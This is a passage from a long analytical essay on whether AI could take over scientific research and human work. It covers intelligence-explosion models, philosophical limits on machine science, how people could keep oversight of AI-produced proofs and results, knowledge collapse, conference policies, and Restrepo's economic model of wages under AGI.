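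A shortage of compute could also stop the acceleration, because AI researchers have to test their ideas on computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. When they measured compute by raw quantity, staff and compute seemed to replace each other easily, with an elasticity of 2.58, well above the boundary of 1 between substitutes and complements. When they measured it by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The study cannot show which estimate is right, because it has only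 27 data points and Whitfill and Wu had to guess research compute from a single reported ratio.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating AI researchers as interchangeable units. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks.

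For each, he calculated a rate of return that has to exceed 1. His central estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but they are so uncertain that either could be well below 1. Both were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. He also left out the compute that experiments need, so Whitfill and Wu's problem remains.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the acceleration would be self-sustaining only if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, each point has made it about 9% more productive, according to a rough calculation from what AI engineers say about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

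Research progress could explode while people are still doing some of the work. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task. Each time the length of task that AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that still needs people, so after five doublings people are left with about 1% of the work they started with. AI could also take over all research and still improve slowly because good ideas had become so hard to find. These models are therefore better evidence about how fast research could go than about whether it will need people.

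### Does science need something that machines lack?

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that machines will never do certain tasks, however much they improve. If one of them is right about a task that science needs, the substitution premise is false. The best way to assess each claim is to ask what result would refute it.

The oldest claim is that machines cannot originate anything. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture refutes this, because nobody knew how to order that discovery. Benjamin Jones suggests why this was possible. If creativity mostly means combining existing ideas, a machine that has read everything has more to combine than a person does. He mentions GNoME, a Google DeepMind system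 that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists had known.

A narrower version of the claim is harder to refute: AI systems can't introduce a concept or question that reorganizes a field, as natural selection did for biology, without a person pointing them in that direction. The famous AI proofs of 2026 all answered questions that people had asked, so none is a clear counterexample. Some evidence also suggests that AI makes research less varied. A study cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. But human scientists chose how to use the AI, so the narrowing may be partly their doing.

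The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds are not machines that follow rules. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, and they argued that a person can still see that this statement is true. The usual reply is that a person can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody could know that about rules as complicated as a modern AI model.

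The argument also protects mathematicians less than it seems to. A program that listed every possible proof would eventually find a proof of any theorem that follows from the standard axioms, so people could be irreplaceable only in choosing new axioms. If Lucas and Penrose were right in a way that mattered for research, there should be theorems mathematicians can prove and machines can't. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to believe there are many such theorems.

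Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that expert skill depends on having a body and on know-how that nobody can write down as rules. He was right about the AI of his time, which followed written rules. Today's models learn from examples, so they don't need written rules, but laboratory work is still a good test of his claim. A laboratory that ran for a year without human hands and recovered from unforeseen faults would refute it. Nobody has reported such a laboratory so far. One automated chemistry workflow described by Hebenstreit and colleagues completed 688 experiments in eight days, but researchers who use automated laboratories report trouble fixing faults remotely and changing direction.

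A more current candidate is **abduction**, the philosopher Charles Peirce's name for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. The computer scientist Erik Larson argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that nobody knows how to program it, and Agrawal and colleagues include it in the judgment they expect people to keep providing. A fair test would be to give AI puzzles whose solutions it couldn't have read and check whether it finds the explanations about as often as good scientists do. The experiment with two unpublished papers came close to this. The agents formed good first hypotheses, which is evidence against the claim that AI can't do so, but their later choices leave open whether AI can tell which hypothesis deserves more work.

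In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rulebook. Searle argued that the man doesn't understand the conversation, and that a computer running a program wouldn't either, however good its answers. Because the argument allows the machine's answers to be perfect, no experiment could refute it, and it gives no reason to think that research would need people to produce its results. But it may give people a reason to study those results. If the purpose of science is for somebody to understand the world, and machines don't understand anything, then a 17-million-line proof that nobody has read doesn't achieve that purpose.

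## Can people stay in charge of research that machines carry out?

In 2026, several mathematicians and philosophers argued that people could still decide what machines should work on after machines had taken over the work of research. People would then be like a retired founder of an engineering firm, who does no work on its bridges but can still dismiss the director. Most of these writers accept that AI may soon outdo people at proving theorems, but they deny that this settles who is in charge.

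Those who defend a human role in research have different aims. Some want people to choose the questions, some want people to understand the answers, and some mainly want people to keep enjoying the work. People could keep one of these and lose the others, since a health minister can choose questions without understanding the answers, and an amateur can enjoy a problem that nobody else cares about.

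### Choosing the questions

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog, Braverman (2026) argues that theorems are important because people value them. Logic can't show which ones matter, because all theorems are equally true and most have no direct use. In the past, mathematicians ranked results largely by difficulty. A result was important if it solved a notoriously hard problem or brought an accepted goal closer. Machines can now overcome technical obstacles on demand, so difficulty has become a poor guide to importance, and Braverman thinks mathematicians must decide openly what they find worthwhile. "A machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", Braverman writes, although AI can help mathematicians explore the options.

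Critics call this moving the goalposts. Braverman replies that moving them is part of the job. If someone found a cheap way to make gold, its price would collapse within hours, and nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for lowering their valuations.

No advance in AI could refute this argument, because it does not depend on people being better than machines at anything. Even an AI that predicted perfectly which theorems people would admire would still be using their admiration as the standard. But a music service can work out what its listeners like and choose the next song without asking them. An AI company could do the same with mathematics, leaving people to supply the standard but make none of the decisions. So the argument shows that people's values remain the measure of research done for people, but not that people will have authority over that research. Braverman seems aware of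 this limit, since he urges mathematicians to stop asking what will happen to their subject and decide what they want to happen.

It also matters which people are in charge. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns that as technology companies become more involved, mathematicians may choose questions because machines can answer them rather than because experts think they are deep. A working group of 16 wrote the declaration after a conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It lists five things that mathematicians value and AI threatens: proofs that bring certainty and understanding, named authors who answer for their results, arguments that anyone can check without proprietary equipment, shared standards of evaluation, and the freedom to set the direction of research.

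The declaration describes AI as of May 2026, and its warnings about hype and unreliable proofs look more dated after the proofs of that summer and autumn than its warning about direction does. At a packed Royal Society meeting in October, some mathematicians suspected AI companies of collecting proofs as trophies, and the audience applauded when someone accused the companies of bad faith, reports Ball (2026), in *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*

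Whether AI could finish mathematics depends on what counts as progress. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, distinguishes two models. On the "checklist" model, progress means proving whatever people have fairly recently designated as major problems. On the "generative encounter" model, mathematics is open-ended, and its development depends on human purpose, desire and experience. An AI that worked through the whole checklist would have completed mathematics on the first model, but on the second there would be new questions to pursue. Kasirzadeh adds that mathematics depends on human purposes "for the time being", which leaves open the possibility that machines could later help set those purposes.

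*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes testing this by building communities of artificial mathematicians, letting them develop their own practices, and comparing the results. If they kept arriving at concepts much like ours, that would suggest that mathematics owes less to human taste than Braverman thinks. His case would be stronger if they pursued mathematics that no one found interesting.

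*The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* extends the argument to science in general. People, rather than nature, make climate research a priority, and what they count as a breakthrough reflects human needs. But this protects scientists much less outside pure mathematics, because patients could tell a machine themselves which treatments they want. Choosing the questions would give people some authority over research, but those people, like the health minister, need not be researchers.

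### Understanding the answers

If mathematics exists to produce theorems, mathematicians may soon have little to contribute. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, think it has four functions, and give a reason why each will still need people:

| Function of mathematics | Why it would still need people |
|---|---|
| Discovering fundamental truths | Someone has to formulate and rank the questions, and the aim is human knowledge, not just more theorems |
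| Forming part of human culture | Someone has to interpret and communicate mathematics, even if machines discover most of it |
| Providing tools for applications | There will be far more mathematics to apply, for example in AI safety |
| Developing people's minds | Students will still want human teachers, because people are social |

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Etingof and Gerovitch admit that AI may also become better than people at formulating questions, and an AI that can prove a theorem can presumably learn to apply it. The reasons based on culture and education are stronger because they concern what happens in people's minds. But a guide can explain paintings without being able to paint, so neither shows that people must do original research.

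Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, concedes even more to AI and is still optimistic. He imagines a machine that has answered the most pressing open questions, asks deeper ones, and writes beautiful explanations of its results. Such a machine would not by itself make people understand its answers, and with so much new mathematics to absorb, Litt expects human mathematicians to be needed more than ever. He advises them not to specialize in whatever AI currently does badly, such as building theories, because universities adapt much more slowly than models improve. András Juhász of Oxford similarly writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve their ability to understand mathematics but not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

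This defense responds to the claim that people are not needed for the output by changing what counts as the output. A machine can produce a proof without anyone's help, but it seems right that it cannot understand the proof for someone else. Yet this makes people necessary as learners, which would not by itself keep mathematicians employed. Litt's conclusion therefore also requires that people learn new mathematics better with help from human mathematicians than from the machine that discovered it. Etingof and Gerovitch offer some evidence from teaching, since universities still teach in person even though students have had excellent online lectures for years. But they attribute this partly to institutional priorities and inertia, which could change.

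### Enjoying the work

Many mathematicians give a simpler reason for their work, which is that they enjoy it. Harris recalls in *Knowledge Collapse* that Stefaan Vaes, on receiving a prize from the Queen of Belgium, told her that mathematicians choose the profession because they like it. Pierre Deligne chose it when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing".

People's work can still have value even if nobody needs its product, because people can enjoy it as a pastime. Bostrom's hobbyists could enjoy science in a world where machines make every discovery. They would be playing, in Deligne's phrase, though not necessarily earning a living from it.

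Some researchers would find this a poor substitute. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote a 2025 blog post called *Please, don't automate science!* At a conference panel on AI for science, he had objected that the speakers wanted to take away work that young researchers love and that gives their lives meaning. When a panelist asked whether he would put the joy of research before a cure for cancer, he answered that people would find the cure eventually, and that getting it sooner was not worth giving up science permanently. He also thinks it is crucial that people stay in charge of their own progress. Kasirzadeh quotes a doctoral student, Kirwin Hampshire, who wrote of a "profound spiritual crisis" at the thought that mathematics might become a quaint craft.

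Togelius and Hampshire value contributing as well as the pleasure of solving puzzles, and they could no longer contribute if the research conclusion came true. Togelius therefore has to ask people not to automate science at all. That would seriously harm others, such as patients who have cancer now and cannot wait decades longer for a cure so that researchers can keep enjoying their work.

### What must people understand to stay in control?

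People often have authority over experts whose work they cannot follow. A patient who knows no medicine can refuse an operation, and a company's board can cancel a product that none of its members could have designed. They can make these decisions sensibly because they can consult others who understand the matter. If nobody understood medicine, a patient could still refuse an operation but could not make an informed choice. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that intellectual agency in mathematics, which includes choosing questions and directing a research program, would be impossible without technical proficiency.

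But in mathematics, Lean greatly reduces how much anyone has to understand, because it leaves people only the formal statement to check. That can be harder than it sounds. Take the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. A correct version, with *N* and *p* standing for whole numbers from zero upward, is:

- For every *N* there is a *p* such that *p* is greater than *N* **and** both *p* and *p* + 2 are prime.

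Now suppose the person or AI that writes the formal statement makes a small slip:

- For every *N* there is a *p* such that **if** *p* is greater than *N*, **then** both *p* and *p* + 2 are prime.

The second version can be proved in one line by choosing *p* = 0. Zero is never greater than *N*, so the condition never applies, and logicians count an "if … then" statement as true when its condition fails. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but it would prove nothing about twin primes. Lean cannot catch the mistake because the file does not contain the author's intention.

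Anyone who knows a little logic can spot this slip. But in research mathematics, the final statement may depend on dozens of definitions, each built from others, and a slip in any of them can change what the theorem means. Some definitions also follow conventions that would surprise an outsider. For example, Lean's main library sets any number divided by zero equal to zero. The *Leiden Declaration* says the difficulty with formal proofs lies in translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one.

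Even when the translation is correct, someone has to judge what the theorem establishes. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof applies to fluids with an external force acting on them, and only someone who knows the problem can see why that matters and what remains open. Still, reading a statement takes far less knowledge than finding or following a 166-page proof, so people can keep authority over mathematics without understanding the proofs, but only if some of them understand the theorems.

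### Fields with no such checker

Most sciences have no automatic checker like Lean. An AI system can suggest an explanation, review the literature and analyze the data within minutes, while a person might need days to check one assumption. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term **verification debt** for the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a result.

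An unchecked idea becomes a risk when people build on it as if it had been checked. Suppose an AI system recommends cells to a team studying liver disease, on the assumption that they respond to drugs as a patient's liver would. Nobody checks this. The team uses the cells to choose a dose, then designs an animal trial around that dose. If the assumption is wrong, the dose and the trial design may be wrong too, and by then the team may have forgotten that it was an assumption.

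The risk of error grows quickly as unchecked steps accumulate. If each step in a chain of reasoning has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, five unchecked steps have a 77% chance of containing no error. For twenty steps, the chance is only 36%.

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose keeping a map of the project that records every important question, claim, source, assumption, test and outcome, whether each came from a person or an AI, and who has checked it. At certain points, which they call **decision gates**, the project stops until a named person has either made sure the outstanding checks are done or explicitly accepted the risk of skipping them. In the liver project, the map would show that the dose and the trial both depend on the unchecked assumption. AI could help maintain the map but could not approve its own work.

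This is a sensible way to organize human authority, but nobody has tested whether it works, and Celik and Al-Hashimi call for trials. They also warn that a polished map could make a weak argument look strong, and that a recorded check may have been superficial. The volume of work to review is another problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts while mathematicians were still working through the Navier–Stokes proof, and some of the new manuscripts later needed revision or withdrawal. If that can happen in the field with the best tools for checking results, a busy biologist in charge of a decision gate may well approve whatever arrives. The biologist's expertise also matters, because a claim that an expert can assess in minutes might take a novice days.

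### Will people lose the knowledge they need?

The most serious objection to the idea that people can stay in charge is that human experts may gradually disappear. Litt is optimistic, but he sees a chance of a world where "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could happen to a whole society. A good decision requires general knowledge that a whole community shares, such as what doctors know about how diseases work, and context-specific knowledge about one case, such as a patient's symptoms. Each kind of knowledge makes the other more useful.

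People usually produce private benefits and shared knowledge together. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system, and if she describes the solution on a public forum, she also adds a little to what all programmers know. She does all the work, but most of the benefit of the description goes to strangers. If an AI agent just fixes the bug for her, she gets everything she wanted for herself, but the description never gets written, and no one person has much reason to mind.

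Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the dynamics to one line:

*G*′ = (1 − *δ*)*G* + *λe*.

Here *G* is the stock of general knowledge this year and *G*′ is the stock next year. The share that goes out of date each year is *δ*, people's average effort is *e*, and each unit of effort adds *λ* to the stock. Suppose *G* is 100, a tenth goes out of date each year, and people's effort adds 10, so the stock stays at 100. Then AI improves and people put in 20% less effort, so they add only 8 a year. The stock falls towards 80, where the yearly loss is also 8.

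If effort stayed at its new level, the decline would stop there. But people with less general knowledge gain less from studying a case, so they cut their effort again. If each cut is sufficiently smaller than the last, the stock settles below 80. Otherwise it keeps falling until almost no general knowledge is left, which Acemoglu and colleagues call **knowledge collapse**. AI would still offer excellent personal advice, but people would know too little to use it.

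Collapse requires two conditions. AI's advice has to be more accurate than a certain threshold, and people have to reduce their effort sharply in response. The second condition is about the *elasticity* of effort. If a 1% gain in accuracy makes people put in 2% less effort, the elasticity is 2. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the result depends heavily on this number, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate. Where people have to keep learning anyway, as in professions with mandatory training, knowledge would erode but not vanish, according to MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026)

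In the model, more accurate AI advice helps each person today, but beyond some point the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the gain. One remedy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents while people rebuild that knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible, and a government seems unlikely to order a medical AI to be less accurate. The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, through open repositories, public forums and professional networks. In the model, this always makes people better off and collapse less likely.

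Some evidence supports the mechanism. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, questions on Stack Overflow, the main public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may have done the same reasoning in private chats instead. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems that add to public knowledge, and if they reliably did, the mechanism would fail. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts who each make one choice about effort, with no older generation to pass on what it knows. Robbins argues that adding one would change the results.

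Research fits the model less well than everyday decisions do, because AI can now add to general knowledge. The Stone Center says this makes collapse less likely, though knowledge would still erode unless the effect was very strong. But general knowledge matters in the model because it lets people interpret advice, and a proof that nobody understands cannot do that. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, expects formal mathematics to split into a layer that people can follow and another, which he calls "Mathslop", of correct results whose proofs nobody has understood. The number of known theorems could then grow enormously while fewer and fewer people could judge what they mean.

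### Will institutions keep training researchers?

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries about the decisions of institutions, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues model individuals who decide to learn less. If AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a laboratory may reasonably hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Its output rises at first, but later there are fewer trained scientists, and eventually too few people know enough to evaluate and correct the AI. Each laboratory can act sensibly at every step and still contribute to this outcome, because the damage takes decades to appear.

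Rebuilding human expertise would also be slow. If a field went a generation without students, it would lose much of its unwritten knowledge, such as when to distrust a result, even though its papers would survive.

Jeannot's argument is plausible, but he offers no hiring data and assumes that institutions train students mainly for the work those students produce, when some have other reasons. Etingof and Gerovitch note that many donors have given money specifically for academic mathematics, which universities generally cannot spend on anything else, and that mathematicians with doctorates have long found good jobs outside universities. Keeping a community of expert mathematicians might also be cheap, since Braverman puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at roughly 8,000. He sees them and the numerate people they teach as a form of defense in depth for a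 society that has to govern machines. Maintaining experimental sciences for the same purpose would cost far more because they need laboratories and much larger staffs.

### What happened to Go players

Go players got better after machines overtook them about a decade ago. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Once such programs existed, players made significantly better decisions. They also tried new moves more often, and these tended to be better than new moves had been before.

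This is good evidence against the view that people inevitably give up once machines surpass them. It also weakens one of Jeannot's comparisons. He fears that AI's theories will be like the moves of chess programs, which even grandmasters cannot always explain. Go programs do not explain their moves either, yet players learned from them. (The size of the improvement is less certain, because a program did the grading and would tend to favor players who copied its style.)

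But Go differs from research in a way that matters for the knowledge-collapse model. Tournament players aren't allowed to let a program choose their moves, so a player who stops studying will lose. AI therefore made studying more rewarding. A researcher, however, can let AI do the work and put their name on the result. To reproduce what happened in Go, research institutions would need occasions when people have to show what they can do themselves.

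### What institutions have done

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has created one such occasion. Its 99-member program committee concluded that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The authors of such papers might then be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. For its 2027 edition, the committee adopted several experimental rules, which it sets out in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*:

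- Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so that authors have to stand behind their work.
- Each submission needs a video in which at least one author explains the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how. Reviewers remain responsible for their own judgments.

STOC also accepts only human authors, according to its call for papers. The video requirement is the most interesting rule because it tests whether authors understand the work, separately from the paper they submit. The video must last 20 to 30 minutes and show the speaker. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

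The rules had less effect on volume. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. The committee had predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. If every submission has a video, watching them all would take at least 555 hours, and reviewers do not have to watch any. A well-coached author could give a convincing talk about a proof they could not have found or repaired, so the video is weaker evidence of understanding than a live discussion would be.

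Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to rely on such discussions when they hire mathematicians and train students, using talks, oral examinations and collaborative work instead of papers alone. FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, is still deciding what to change. Its organizers, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, are collecting opinions through the *FOCS community survey* until January 4, 2027, but the result will not be binding.

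Conferences and universities can require people to understand the research they present, but they cannot decide what AI companies investigate. OpenAI released its October manuscripts on a code-sharing site, where it needed no committee's approval. The *Leiden Declaration* notes that mathematicians have a recognized voice in academic and public policy but "no comparable role" in the corporate decisions that increasingly affect their field.

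## Would an economy still need human work?

Most people have never worked in research, so they could remain as necessary as before even if AI did all of it. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages and growth if AI could also do the farming, building and nursing. In his model, people keep working and earning, but their work makes less and less difference to how much the economy produces.

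### Two premises and two kinds of work

Restrepo's results follow from two premises:

- **Finite-cost premise.** For every kind of valuable work, some finite amount of compute can replace a person who does it.
- **Growing-compute premise.** The economy's total compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

The finite-cost premise means that AI could do any job, not that it will. If replacing a hairdresser takes an enormous amount of compute, its owner may earn more by using it for something else. For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy machines use along with their compute. He anticipates the objection that therapy and medicine need a human touch, and replies that enough compute can make up for whatever AI lacks. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical AI because it lacked that touch. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly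 want to get well, but his critics have found harder cases.

He then divides work into two kinds. Output can grow forever only if the amount of **bottleneck work**, or the value of an extra hour of it, keeps increasing. Output can grow forever even if the amount of **supplementary work** stays fixed and the value of an extra hour of it is limited. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include feeding people, producing energy, maintaining national security and advancing science. Supplementary work includes crafts, literature and hospitality, and he concedes that it may also include academic economics.

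Restrepo uses "bottleneck" to mean work that a growing economy always needs more of, whether people or machines do it. People usually use the word for the one step that still needs a person, so some economists at the conference where he presented the paper wanted a different term, according to Benzell and Fradkin in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their economics podcast.

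### A small economy, step by step

Suppose an economy produces only meals and reports, and people want one report with every meal. It has 100 workers and 10,000 units of compute. In an hour, each worker can cook one meal or write one report. AI needs 10 units of compute to cook a meal in that time and 1 to write a report.

1. **AI takes on all bottleneck work.** It seems best for people to do all the cooking, because an hour of cooking saves ten times as much compute as an hour of writing. But 100 people can cook only 100 meals, and nobody wants the extra reports. AI therefore has to cook as well. In any economy with enough compute, bottleneck work left entirely to people would hold up growth until automating it was worth the cost.
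2. **Output becomes a sum.** The 100 cooks save 1,000 units of compute, so the economy produces as much as 11,000 units would without people. A meal and its report take 11 units, which makes 1,000 pairs an hour.
3. **The cost of compute caps wages.** No employer will pay a cook more than the price of 10 units of compute, which is 10/11 of a pair. Competition between employers pushes the wage up to that level. People who do supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise AI would replace them.
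4. **People's share of income tends to zero.** The cooks receive 1,000/11,000 of the income, or about 9%. If compute grows to 109,000 units, output rises tenfold to 10,000 pairs. Each cook earns exactly as much as before, so their share falls to 0.9%.

In general, output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is machine compute, *H* is human work measured by the compute needed to replace it, and *A* is the output from each unit of compute. (Supplementary work that AI leaves to people adds a further amount, which is also limited by the cost of replacing them.) In today's economy, more machines usually make each worker more productive, so wages can grow along with output. In the formula, extra machines only add to what people produce.

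Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of **comparative advantage**. Even if AI is better than people at everything, people and AI can both gain from trade if people concentrate on the work where their disadvantage is smallest. The small economy follows this principle, since all the people cook. But the principle does not guarantee people any particular share of the income. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, it can produce both goods, and its costs then set their relative prices. In the small economy, AI is the larger partner, so the price of a meal depends on the cost of compute. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* adds that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food.

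### How small could people's share become?

Once AI does all the bottleneck work, people's share of income is at most

*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

One way to estimate *H* is to multiply the number of people by the computing power of a brain. With 8 billion people at 10¹⁸ operations a second each, *H* is 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second. The human share falls below 1% when machine compute exceeds 99 times that, or about 7.9 × 10²⁹.

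The world is still far from that level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so together the chips could do about 3 × 10²² a second. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled every year, it would reach 10³⁰ in about 16 years.

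The brain figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Restrepo gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ in one place and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four ways to estimate it. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, which published the report, he wrote that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match human performance. At that figure, people's share would fall below 1% at just under 10²⁷, and compute tripling every year would reach that level in about nine years instead of 16. The growth rate of compute matters much more. If compute grew by only 20% a year, reaching 10³⁰ would take about 95 years.

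The calculation also bases *H* on the computing power of human brains, when it should use the compute AI needs to do people's *work*, which could be far more or far less. The 8 billion people it counts include children and retired people. The calculation is therefore better at showing the direction of change than at giving a date.

### What happens when AI also does the science?

In an extended version of the model, a share *λ* of compute goes to research. Research raises the level of technology, *Z*, which multiplies output. Technology grows at the rate

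*Ż*/*Z* = *B*(*λQ* + *R*) / *Z*^*β*.

Here *R* is the work of human scientists measured in compute, *B* is how productive research is, and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. As compute grows, *R* matters less. In the model, technology would progress only as fast as the population grows without AGI, but with AGI it can keep progressing even while the population shrinks.

If compute grows at a steady rate *g*, technology eventually grows at *g*/*β* and output at *g* + *g*/*β*. For example, with *g* = 20% and *β* = 2, technology grows by 10% a year and output by 30%. That would be very fast, but the growth rate would stay constant rather than accelerate without limit.

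This result depends partly on Restrepo's assumptions about compute. Ord's equation allows an explosion because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. In Restrepo's model, the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling, and total compute grows at the same rate whatever the AI researchers discover. The model therefore shows that science could be automated without causing an explosion, but it doesn't rule one out.

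It also suggests that scientists may lose importance early. If technology lags behind what the available compute could support, the best plan is to give science extra compute during the transition and move some of it to production later.

### Useful but not missed

Restrepo writes that "AGI does not render labor redundant", because human work still frees compute for other uses. Yet he ends the paper by saying that "we would not be missed". These statements are consistent, as the small economy shows. Every cook is useful there, because output falls if one stays at home. But if half the cooks stay at home, output falls by only 4.5% with 10,000 units of compute, and by 0.45% with 109,000. By contrast, he says that today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

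Restrepo thinks people would lose more than income, because work has also given them recognition for improving society. Supplementary jobs might preserve some of that recognition. People could keep working in hospitality and live performance because AI would be more valuable elsewhere. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents this as Restrepo's main prediction, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility". The model doesn't show how many of today's jobs are supplementary.

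### Could total wages fall?

Restrepo also argues wages as a whole cannot fall below their level before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before. They would produce 1% of what the old economy produced, since Restrepo assumes output scales in proportion to inputs. If they had been earning less than that in the AGI economy, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must have been earning at least that much.

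The result applies to workers as a whole, so some could still lose badly. If compute is the main limit on automation, wages change gradually as AI takes over one task after another. If the main limit is AI's capabilities, each breakthrough can displace people suddenly. Workers who do the last task that AI cannot do may earn very high wages, then lose that premium once AI can do it too.

The argument also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. Farmers in the zone would also need land and energy, and might have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, which would limit the damage. He adds that even if it didn't, the combined income from labor, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources just as they own their labor. This is true of people as a group, but a tenant farmer could become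 poorer while the landlord became richer.

Epoch AI's article on subsistence wages explains how a fixed supply of land could lower wages. Suppose land receives 10% of income, and labor (including AI workers) and capital both grow a hundredfold while land stays fixed. In a standard model, wages are then multiplied by 100^(−0.1), or 0.63, so they fall by 37% unless better technology makes up for it. The article expects better technology to support wages for many years, but not forever, because physical limits constrain what can be invented. AI workers could also survive on wages that would not buy a person enough food. The article's guess is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Even if wages fell that far, people could still live well on dividends or government payments.

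It is uncertain how far automation would raise rents. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows that the effect depends on total spending on automated goods. If the price of these goods halves and people buy only slightly more of them, they have money left over to bid up the price of land. If they buy three times as much, they spend more on automated goods than before, and rents fall.

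In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell thinks scarce land would push wages down only weakly under conditions close to today's, because natural resources receive a relatively small share of income. But he argues that wages could fall even if land were plentiful. A warehouse owner can buy a forklift for a worker or a robot that needs no worker. As robots improve, owners buy more robots and fewer forklifts, which makes the remaining workers less productive. Restrepo's model cannot include this effect because its only capital is compute. Benzell and Fradkin make the same criticism and also doubt that an AI economy would leave a separate human economy the resources it needed.

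But wages could also rise far above Restrepo's cap if people kept contributing something that machines could not fully copy. Trammell gives the example

*Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)²,

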